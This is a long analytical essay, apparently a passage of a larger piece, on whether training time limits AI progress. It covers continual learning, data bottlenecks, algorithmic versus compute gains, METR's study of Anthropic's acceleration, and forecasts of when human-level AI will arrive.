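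Patel ran into the first weakness himself. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would undo an improvement they had made together because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replies that Claude could write the reason into the code as a comment, as a human programmer would. He thinks that example collections, add-ons and occasional retraining could fix most of Patel's complaints. He also points out that people need a lot of training. After a first degree, an American doctor spends four years at medical school and four more as a resident.

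In 2026 these methods still fell well short of a human employee. Forethought finds that models learn much more efficiently within a session than in training, but less flexibly than people and over shorter periods. Its essay suggests that lasting improvement may require models to store what they learn as internal "thoughts" instead of words, and perhaps a design change as large as the introduction of the transformer.

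Some of the shortfall is deliberate. According to Forethought, AI companies' most successful sales pitch to businesses is a promise never to train on their data. A model sold on these terms can't carry lessons from one business to another, even if its algorithm is capable of doing so.

### Forethought's route around the data problem

Forethought proposes that automated AI researchers get around the shortage of job data by first finding a more efficient learning algorithm, using digital tasks inside a data centre. They would develop a method on some tasks and test it on very different ones. For example, they might develop it on programming and mathematics, then test whether it can learn an online game, specialist accounting software and an awkward government computer system. Forethought argues that a method that passed these tests would probably work on real jobs too. There are precedents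 for such generalisation. The transformer began as a way to process text and now handles images, sound and robot control, and people use brains that evolution shaped for hunting to do string theory.

These examples are good evidence that learning methods can transfer, but weaker evidence that a method chosen for fast, clearly scored tasks will suit slow, ambiguous ones. Forethought's test therefore includes a few real-world tasks, which would have to run at real-world speed.

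Once the algorithm existed, the data for each job could come from people who wore cameras and recorded their screens:

1,000 people × 4 months = 4,000 months, or 333 years of experience

At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 667,000 hours, roughly 50% more than in Waymo's driving study. Recording more jobs would take more people but no more time. The essay estimates that AI would automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion.

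### Slow results, unique jobs and private data

Four months of recordings contain many decisions whose results nobody knows yet. If people make decisions at an even rate and each result takes d months to arrive, the share of results known at the end is 1 − d/4:

| Time until the result | Share known after four months |
|---|---|
| One week | 94% |
| One month | 75% |
| Three months | 25% |
| Four months or more | None |

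Recording a million people instead of a thousand would not change these shares. The recordings would still cover a salesperson's work well, but they would show an investor's or a town planner's decisions with almost none of the outcomes.

Old records can fill some of the gap, because companies know how their decisions from ten years ago turned out, but they seldom have detailed records of how people made those decisions. Human careers are also too short for people to learn mainly from slow results. Someone who runs election campaigns for thirty years sees about seven four-year cycles, yet many people become good at the job after one or two, so they must learn most of it from colleagues, earlier campaigns and quicker signals such as polls. An AI could use all of these too.

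When only one person holds a job, four months of recording gives only four months of experience. Forethought expects an AI to learn such a job by shadowing the person, as an apprentice does. This might take months if the algorithm learned as efficiently as a human successor, but it might be impossible with today's algorithms because the person would retire long before producing enough examples.

Companies may also refuse to share their data, since an AI trained on it could help their competitors. The essay suggests that AI companies could pay very high prices for the data or train a separate model for each customer. Separate models would learn more slowly. If the 1,000 people were split evenly among ten companies, each model would get 33 years of experience instead of 333.

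Even high prices might not persuade companies to sell their data. In Forethought's example, three companies each earn $1 a year from making sandwiches. If all three sell their data, the industry's yearly profit rises to $9, or $3 each. But if only two sell, the third can demand $4 for its data. Each company is better off as the last to sell, so the deal may collapse. Forethought isn't sure how realistic this is, and thinks that competition would eventually push most companies into adopting AI. Any delay before then would come from bargaining, so AI that learned faster could not shorten it.

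### Experiments that take as long as they take

Byrnes and a critic have debated a more basic limit, the time a system must spend waiting for the world to respond. Byrnes expects a future brain-like algorithm to train to adult level in perhaps a couple of weeks. The critic replied that such a system would sooner or later need data that no computer holds, and would have to act on the world to get it. The response could take a long time, depending on what the system was studying. AlphaZero never had to wait because the rules of a board game contain everything the program needs.

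Byrnes agreed that an AI can't know things it has had no way to find out. In his view, general intelligence is the ability to work things out, so it doesn't require knowing everything already. An AI that had never heard of cryptocurrency could master it in a day by reading about it and trying the code. For questions that need experiments, he imagines one AI running hundreds of thousands of them at once, day and night.

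That would speed up science greatly, but a trial that follows patients for five years would still take five years. The critic is right about these delays, and they limit how fast an AI can make certain discoveries. But human scientists face the same delays, so the delays do not stop an AI from being as capable as a human scientist.

### Whether learning on the job has to come first

Patel argues that no fixed set of skills can automate even one job, because the work changes from day to day. He also finds it very implausible that automated researchers could discover how to learn efficiently when they lack a learning ability that children have. He expects continual learning to improve gradually and to reach human level in another five to ten years.

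The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagrees in a reply to Patel's June essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He expects AI to automate AI research by using far more data, compute and practice tasks, before it can learn on the job as efficiently as the best people. He estimates that a human lifetime of thinking takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and large training runs were heading for 10^27, over 3,000 times as much. A system that learned as well as a person from the same data and compute would therefore be vastly superhuman almost at once. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, similarly imagines developers starting with clumsy weekly retraining, which AI researchers then replace with something better within months.

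Forethought's essay agrees with Greenblatt but raises a problem. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of pages about it. When AI systems doing research invent something new, no such pages will exist, so they may be worse at using their own inventions than at using ours. Forethought would be surprised if this and other data problems more than doubled the length of the software intelligence explosion. A commenter on the essay was less confident, arguing that good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field, which may itself require learning as efficiently as a person does.

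If Patel and the commenter are right, human-level AI requires a better learning algorithm. Finding one could take years of research, but the algorithm might then train quickly. If Greenblatt is right, learning on the job mainly affects how soon AI spreads through the economy.

Slow data from individual jobs would delay Hugh-Jones's economic AGI but not his cognitive AGI, if AI is judged by the same standard as people. A town planner who moves from Leeds to Bristol can't do the new job properly on the first day, but nobody concludes that the planner lacks human intelligence.

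## Measurements of what compute and better methods contribute

Models have improved greatly since 2020, although no developer has reported training one for even a year. Most of the improvement must therefore come from something other than longer training runs, and the competing explanations are more compute and better ideas. Researchers have tried to measure how much each contributes, but the two are hard to separate because some of the best ideas help only with a great deal of compute.

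### The same result with less compute

Estimates of algorithmic progress compare how much training compute methods from different years need to reach the same performance. Developers usually use the saved compute to train a better model, so researchers also measure effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines growth in effective compute as how many times as much compute an older model's developers would have needed, using the algorithms of their time, to match a newer model. The definition allows them about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale. A model trained with twice the compute of an older one and methods twice as efficient has four times the effective compute.

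In older fields, better methods and better hardware contributed similar amounts. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites Grace's 2013 study of chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem, which found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Grace thought these figures were optimistic, because people are more likely to notice problems where progress is fast.

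Most estimates of the efficiency gain from better language-model methods are between twofold and threefold a year. Epoch AI estimates threefold, with a range from twofold to sixfold, and the GPT-2 measure that Cunningham and colleagues use gives about 2.5-fold. Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and found that methods had become more than 10,000 times as efficient in ten years, which is also about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compare this with a 10-million-fold rise in training compute, or fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, methods supplied about 36% of the combined growth and compute supplied the rest.

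If compute for the leading models grows 4.8-fold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows about 14-fold. Training runs have lengthened only 1.4-fold a year, so each day of a leading run provides about ten times as much effective compute as a day did a year earlier. With the low and high estimates for methods, that daily increase is 7-fold or 21-fold.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the time has fallen from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, through 82 successive improvements. Because the hardware was fixed, the whole 33-fold gain came from ideas, including ways to keep the chips busier. METR estimates that each 1% speed-up took people about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas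 that failed. At that rate the full gain took some 5,600 hours, or less than three years of one person's work, though METR stresses that its estimate is very uncertain. For this model at least, what it had to learn did not determine how long training took, but the model learns nothing that takes long to find out.

### How much comes from better data

Algorithmic progress, as most researchers define it, includes better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of data from that of other improvements. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They trained small models with combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests.

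Switching from the 2019 training text to the 2025 text increased compute efficiency 12-fold, and switching from the 2019 training recipe to the 2025 recipe increased it 3.7-fold. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, and data account for about two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

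The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. By 2025, public collections drew on the whole web, and their makers trained programs to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han think such filtering may matter less at the frontier, because large models have more room to absorb bad text than small ones. Strict filtering can also leave a developer with so little text that the model has to train on it dozens of times, which makes the model worse. Their largest runs used a ten-millionth of 10^26 FLOP, so the two-thirds share may not apply to leading models.

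The finding still matters for the argument about time. Nobody is producing another internet's worth of human text, and Patel and Han did not test whether AI-generated text can replace new human text. If it can't, developers will depend more on data from people at work and from the physical world, some of which arrive slowly. So far, though, better data have let models learn more from the same amount of training.

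### Gains that appear only at scale

Patel and Han also warn against concluding that model design matters less than data. They argue that design has helped mainly by making very large runs possible, because training tends to become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow as models and clusters grow. A test at 10^19 FLOP is too small to measure this benefit.

Gundlach and colleagues found a similar problem with the standard estimates when they looked for the innovations behind Ho and colleagues' figure of a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much efficiency fell. Together these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and others in the literature added less than another factor of ten. They then trained models at several scales and found that the transformer's advantage over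 an older design, the LSTM, grows with compute. By extrapolating to larger models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

An LSTM has to read a text one token after another, whereas a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once. The transformer, which accounts for most of the measured progress, therefore also shortened training time considerably. The 6,930-fold figure leaves out this benefit because it measures only the number of operations.

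Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one at 10^17 FLOP, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A university group training at 10^20 FLOP would find it 16 times as efficient, and a leading company training at 10^26 would find it about 1,000 times as efficient. The extra factor of 64 requires both the new design and the additional compute, so it makes no sense to credit it to only one of them. The measured rate of progress also depends on the starting point, and is much faster when today's methods are compared with an LSTM than with an early transformer.

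The usual calculation ignores this. It treats capability as algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, C = A × T, and credits algorithms with any growth in C that T does not explain. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while T is greater than A. Once A reaches T, further improvements add nothing until the developer has more compute. In that case, AI researchers could invent far better algorithms but would have to wait for more chips to get most of the benefit.

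A developer can reach the scale at which an idea becomes useful by adding chips or by training for longer. Gains that depend on scale are therefore a reason to want more total compute, but they aren't evidence that longer training achieves anything that more chips cannot.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Researchers also need compute to test ideas before anyone builds a finished model. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu, gives two conflicting estimates of whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of experimental compute. The estimates conflict because they define a unit of compute differently.

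Whitfill and Wu infer the elasticity of substitution from how laboratories changed their mix of staff and compute as the relative cost of the two changed. Suppose a laboratory has 100 times as much research compute per researcher as it did some years ago, and the leading models also take 100 times as much compute to train. In the baseline model, compute per researcher has risen 100-fold, so the laboratory seems to have switched readily from labour to cheaper compute. In the alternative model, compute is measured by the number of experiments it allows at close to frontier scale, and each researcher can run as many of those as before. If the mix stays the same while relative costs change a great deal, the two inputs look like complements, and extra researchers can't replace missing experiments.

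Which model is better depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. The transformer's history favours the alternative model, because researchers would have badly underestimated the transformer from a small test. But Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage by extrapolating the trend from experiments well below frontier scale. Researchers who can do this reliably need fewer large experiments.

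People working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, which further limits the gains from adding researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* represents this with an exponent, λ, on research effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling the research effort raises the pace of progress by only 41%.

Training time can slow research too. An experiment that uses a tenth of the frontier run's compute on a tenth of its chips takes as long as the frontier run. If each test takes three months and six ideas have to be tested one after another, the work takes a year and a half. A laboratory with spare chips could shorten each test, so the delay is partly due to a shortage of compute. The delay also slows the search for a method, and is little evidence of how long a model needs to train once the method exists.

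### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Log-perplexity is the average prediction error per token. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models score below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. At 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, the equivalent choice is among 2.1 tokens.

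*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fitted two straight lines to the record of 13 models, leaving out an unreleased one. Pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

Steady growth in compute would not produce this pattern, because in the Chinchilla formula each tenfold increase in compute removes less error than the one before. The curve should therefore flatten unless compute or methods start to improve faster. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. This explanation supports both rival accounts but does not separate the contribution of research from that of compute.

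gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a more ordinary history. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Having fixed its problems, the company could apply the accumulated ideas and use chips it had not been able to exploit. The post puts five or six months between that model and the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and says outsiders usually estimate the largest runs at three to four months.

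Runs of that length would be much shorter than the seven and a half months that Epoch AI's trend predicts for late 2026. OpenAI has not published the dates of its runs, so some may have lasted longer or overlapped. But the fastest improvement in the record happened within a single year, so it cannot have come from a run of several years that began with the new methods.

### Doubts about the loss record

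Mowshowitz reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. He also mentions a concern that the record may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the same code now makes 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and the loss per token rises by about 5% for an equally good model. At a loss of 0.9, that is a rise of 0.045, equal to two years of progress at the pre-2026 rate. An uncorrected change of this kind would hide real progress before 2026 and make the later acceleration look sharper.

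Microsoft's MAI-2 base model scored 0.819 on the same test with the same tokens, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that the low recent scores are specific to OpenAI, but it does not establish when the improvement began.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, because some of the code is unpredictable. With compute divided optimally between model size and data, the Chinchilla formula makes the loss above this floor proportional to

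1 / compute^(0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28)), or about 1 / compute^0.154

The exponents come from DeepMind's models and ordinary text, so they can give only a rough illustration for OpenAI's code:

| Assumed floor | Growth in effective compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3-fold |
| 0.5 | 19-fold |
| 0.6 | 74-fold |

The same fall in loss could therefore mean a modest or a very large gain in ability. OpenAI expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains as models approach the lowest possible loss.

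Pretraining loss also misses everything a model learns afterwards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply and raised this objection. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests on one scale. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

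| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's reasoning models gained 22 points with almost no change in loss, and GPT-4.5 scored lower than o3 despite having a clearly lower loss. The slow decline in loss from 2023 to 2025 is therefore not evidence that progress had stalled. Much of the progress came from reinforcement learning, the stage in which waiting for results could matter most, but the loss figures do not indicate how long that stage took.

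### METR's study of Anthropic

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress across all stages of training is roughly twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's staff saw Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. The growth of AECI scores sped up 1.9-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

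According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices of method give results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR says the lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's warning that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

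METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. In informal polls, staff said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treats as very weak evidence. If they were right, a 12-fold rise in research labour doubled progress, an elasticity of only about 0.28, which would suggest that something else, such as experiments, was holding research back. More probably, the staff overestimated their gains, or the newest model had not been in use long enough to affect the results.

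The timing may have another explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did not. Anthropic may have had the same speed-up a year later, when it scaled up the same kind of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports the first part of this explanation, as it found that the best scores grew 90% faster from April 2024. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) finds that a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits METR's data quite well. Both readings allow for some help from AI, but less than METR guessed.

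Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from settling the question. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for researchers who saw it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. This suggests that methods are an important part of the cause, since a competitor could copy a method much more easily than a data centre.

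The most important point for the argument about time is that METR is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Longer runs would have increased training compute unless Anthropic had used less computing power at any one time. So longer training could explain the acceleration only if extra days improved a model even when total compute grew no faster than before, and no public evidence suggests this.

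Anthropic's disclosures suggest that its training runs are fairly short. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company built three unreleased models in about six months and finished training them between July and October. In December, McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that led the field, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, often much less (the figure appears in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)). That is under a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Anthropic has not said how many chips it used, but 100,000 H100s running at 40% of capacity would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days.

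## Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive

In November 2026, several forecasters moved their dates earlier by years because METR had found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. A panel of experts had answered a similar question that spring, and its median date was 2050. Few forecasts treat training time separately. Most either convert it into compute or include it implicitly in a trend, so a forecaster who changed their mind about how long a machine needs to learn might not need to change the date.

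### Dates from the computing power of a brain

The oldest method compares computers with the brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, based on how many operations a brain performs per second. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil settled on 2029. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) rates this method's record as surprisingly good. The method leaves out learning, though, because it estimates only when computers will be fast enough.

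Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report added the cost of learning. She estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, which she defined as AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, and then when somebody could afford that much. Epoch AI describes the six hypotheses, or "biological anchors", that she used for the first step. She gave each a weight:

| Anchor | What sets the training compute | Weight |
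|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The operations a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model that gets quick feedback | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same model with slower feedback | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same model with very slow feedback | 15% |
| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
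| Evolution | All the operations nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than any anchor suggests | 10% |

The lifetime anchor implies the earliest date, although it sounds the most like a claim that a machine needs a childhood. It counts the computation a human brain does in 32 years but doesn't require training to last that long. Even with Cotra's thousandfold allowance for inefficient computers, the total is only about 10^27 FLOP. If training compute has kept growing on trend, the largest runs have already passed that figure, and they took months.

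Cotra's effective horizon length treats slow feedback in the same way. If the horizon is a thousand times longer, training needs a thousand times more FLOP. Effective compute for leading models now grows about 14-fold a year, so the delay is

ln 1,000 / ln 14 = 2.6 years

In 2020, Cotra assumed slower growth in compute, so the same increase in required compute added more years to her forecast. Under either growth assumption, the forecast treats training time only as extra compute that developers will be able to buy later. The method omits any delay that arises because some things must be learned before others, since waiting uses no FLOP.

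Cotra's median date was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think training on short tasks might be enough. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her report with predicting the AI boom but says a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and puts most current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

Tom Davidson extended Cotra's method in a report for Open Philanthropy, where Cotra had also worked. His model estimates how far AI has to progress to go from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them, and divides that distance by a speed that rises as AI takes over more of the research. It assumes that AGI will come from scaling up and improving current approaches, so it leaves out the possibility that a missing idea will delay AGI. The training requirement also allows developers two to five years to experiment and design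 the training run, which is longer than any training run on record has lasted.

Davidson's model, with its original settings, predicted AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, newer data on compute and algorithms move that prediction to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The date moved by about a decade because progress was faster than Davidson expected, not because of his view of how a machine learns.

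### How the AI Futures Project's model works

The AI Futures Project thinks there is now better evidence than the brain for how much effective compute human-level AI needs. Its model works roughly as follows:

1. It estimates the effective compute needed for the Automated Coder, the AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The original version did this by extrapolating METR's time horizons.
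2. It projects the leading company's compute and research staff.
3. As AI improves, it does more of the coding, and later more of the work that needs "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.
4. Faster research makes software more efficient. This raises effective compute, which makes the AI better at research again.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to do the first step, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The method tracks the speed-up minus one, which has to rise from 1 to 19, or 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time nearer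 three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027.

This calculation doesn't explicitly include training time. The past doubling time does reflect how long past runs took, because programmers could use a better model only after its training finished. But if research speeds up and training runs don't get shorter, the extrapolation will overestimate the pace of progress.

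Until August, the full model had a more serious gap in that AI researchers could benefit from new algorithms before anyone had trained a model with them. It now simulates the leading AI model's training run, which makes progress after the Automated Coder somewhat slower and very fast progress less likely. This agrees with Davidson's result that retraining delays an intelligence explosion by months but does not prevent one.

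Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, worried that the model might have missed other steps that have to happen in order. In a quarter of his simulations, he therefore set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts. This minimum is the closest any of these forecasts comes to a delay that more chips cannot shorten. It is a guess to allow for unknown steps, not an estimate of how long learning takes.

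The forecasting model treats data from the outside world even more crudely, assuming that they improve in step with algorithms. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, expects that modelling data properly would push his dates back "a bit", and adjusts them by judgement. Kokotajlo wrote in the AI Futures Project's 2025 post that continual learning and data efficiency were the two limitations of current AI he found most plausible. He suspected that companies could compensate by learning from all their deployed agents at once and regularly updating the AI model. If he is wrong, no variable in the forecasting model would reflect the mistake before the trends slowed.

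### The move to 2027

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's report on Anthropic to mean that AI's help had raised the pace of progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this speedup less than a 4% chance by November.

All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They reached the first date in several ways:

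| Method | Date of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Davidson's toy model, assuming software progress can feed on itself | Some time in 2027 |
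| Run the full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because much of the evidence comes from one company. The February date is also hard to fit with ordinary training, because it fell about three months after the forecast came out and outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. An AI that arrived in February would probably have to come from a run that had already begun, or from better use of an existing model. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most simulations that reach 1.7.

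The group's forecasts have moved by years, both later and earlier. In December 2025, the new model with Lifland's settings predicted a superhuman coder five years later than the old model had. Two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, accounting for the compute needed for experiments added another, and changes to various estimates made up the rest. The AI Futures Project reported that by spring 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher then moved from about 2030 to 2027 in November.

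Revisions this large suggest that nobody should put much weight on a particular year. New estimates of how much AI helps with research changed the dates much more than adding the training run in August did, so those estimates matter more in this kind of forecast.

### Objections to the 2027 date

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that such forecasts rely on benchmark results that AI does not match in real work. Forecasts that convert scores on a general capabilities index into METR's time horizons predict that AI agents can complete tasks 33 times as long as those they complete reliably inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those they complete reliably at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshoots by a factor of more than 100.

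The gap may not last. As Naam points out, a factor of 100 is only about seven doublings, which would take 28 months at one every four months. His stronger evidence is the slow growth of OpenAI's own horizon from June to October. The record is short, but the tasks are AI research, the work a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to take over, so the results bear on the 2027 date more directly than those from METR's tidier tasks.

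Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's September argument that AI research has diminishing returns and that faster progress would need exponentially more compute and money. These are reasons to think that a shortage of ideas and compute will hold AI back, but they have little to do with how long models train.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) comes closer to the argument about time. Tadepalli accepts that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research, but says it is not evidence about the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI better than experts at everything. People who expect a long wait usually think that step depends on data from outside AI research, which may be slow to collect, so METR's evidence gives them no reason to change their minds. The AI Futures Project, describing its own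 model, concedes that its translation from research ability to general ability is "very rough".

Tadepalli also doubts the 1.7-fold figure. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use its best current models instead of an older one, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. He calculates that AI this useful makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast, but speeds up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. He expects the true effect at Anthropic to be larger, but not by much, and thinks extra compute for experiments explains about as much of the acceleration as AI's help does.

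Others agree with the direction of the update but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Surveys and panels

Surveys can cover everything that might delay human-level AI, including slow training, because each respondent decides what to take into account. But a median date does not show anyone's reasons. Somebody who answers 2050 may expect a shortage of chips, a long search for ideas, a machine that needs decades of training, or regulation.

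The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a poll taken between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel included AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that

- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, judged by 2025 performance; and
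- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The panelists estimated the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, rather than directly forecasting when it would exist. They also estimated the year of that agreement, assuming it happened. The median expert gave an 80% probability and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% probability, with a median year of 2047.

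Those years leave out the 20% chance that human-level AI doesn't arrive this century. If we treat the experts' medians as one person's forecast, the overall probability that it arrives by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% when the probability conditional on arrival this century reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, which gives a date of about 2057.

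Asking what a panel will agree on also complicates the forecasts, because an AI might meet the definition some time before most panelists accepted that it did. The Forecasting Research Institute once misreported the answers to another question that asked panelists to predict the panel's later judgement, and had to correct its report.

The panel may have underestimated short-term progress. Its experts forecast that the best model would have an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the poll was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert gave AI a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, whereas the superforecasters said 2028. The panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, so it might give earlier dates today.

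### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The wording of a survey question can change the median forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, cited by the AI Futures Project, the median was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task without help, but 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. A machine that can do every task better than people should also be able to do every job, so much of the 69-year gap must come from how people respond to the question. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tried to compare well-known forecasters using one definition of AGI, the point at which AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. It admits that this definition fits some of their forecasts only loosely.

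| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution | About 2050 (median) |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | 2027 (likely) |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | The panel agrees that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters (medians, if this century) |

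Differences in definition cannot explain the gap between the last two rows. Outperforming top experts is a higher standard than beating someone at the 90th percentile, so it should take longer, but its forecast date is much earlier. The panel's limits on cost and its need for agreement might explain a few years of delay, but hardly twenty. The AI Futures Project also excludes deliberate slowdowns, while the panel does not, and this difference could matter more if governments intervene.

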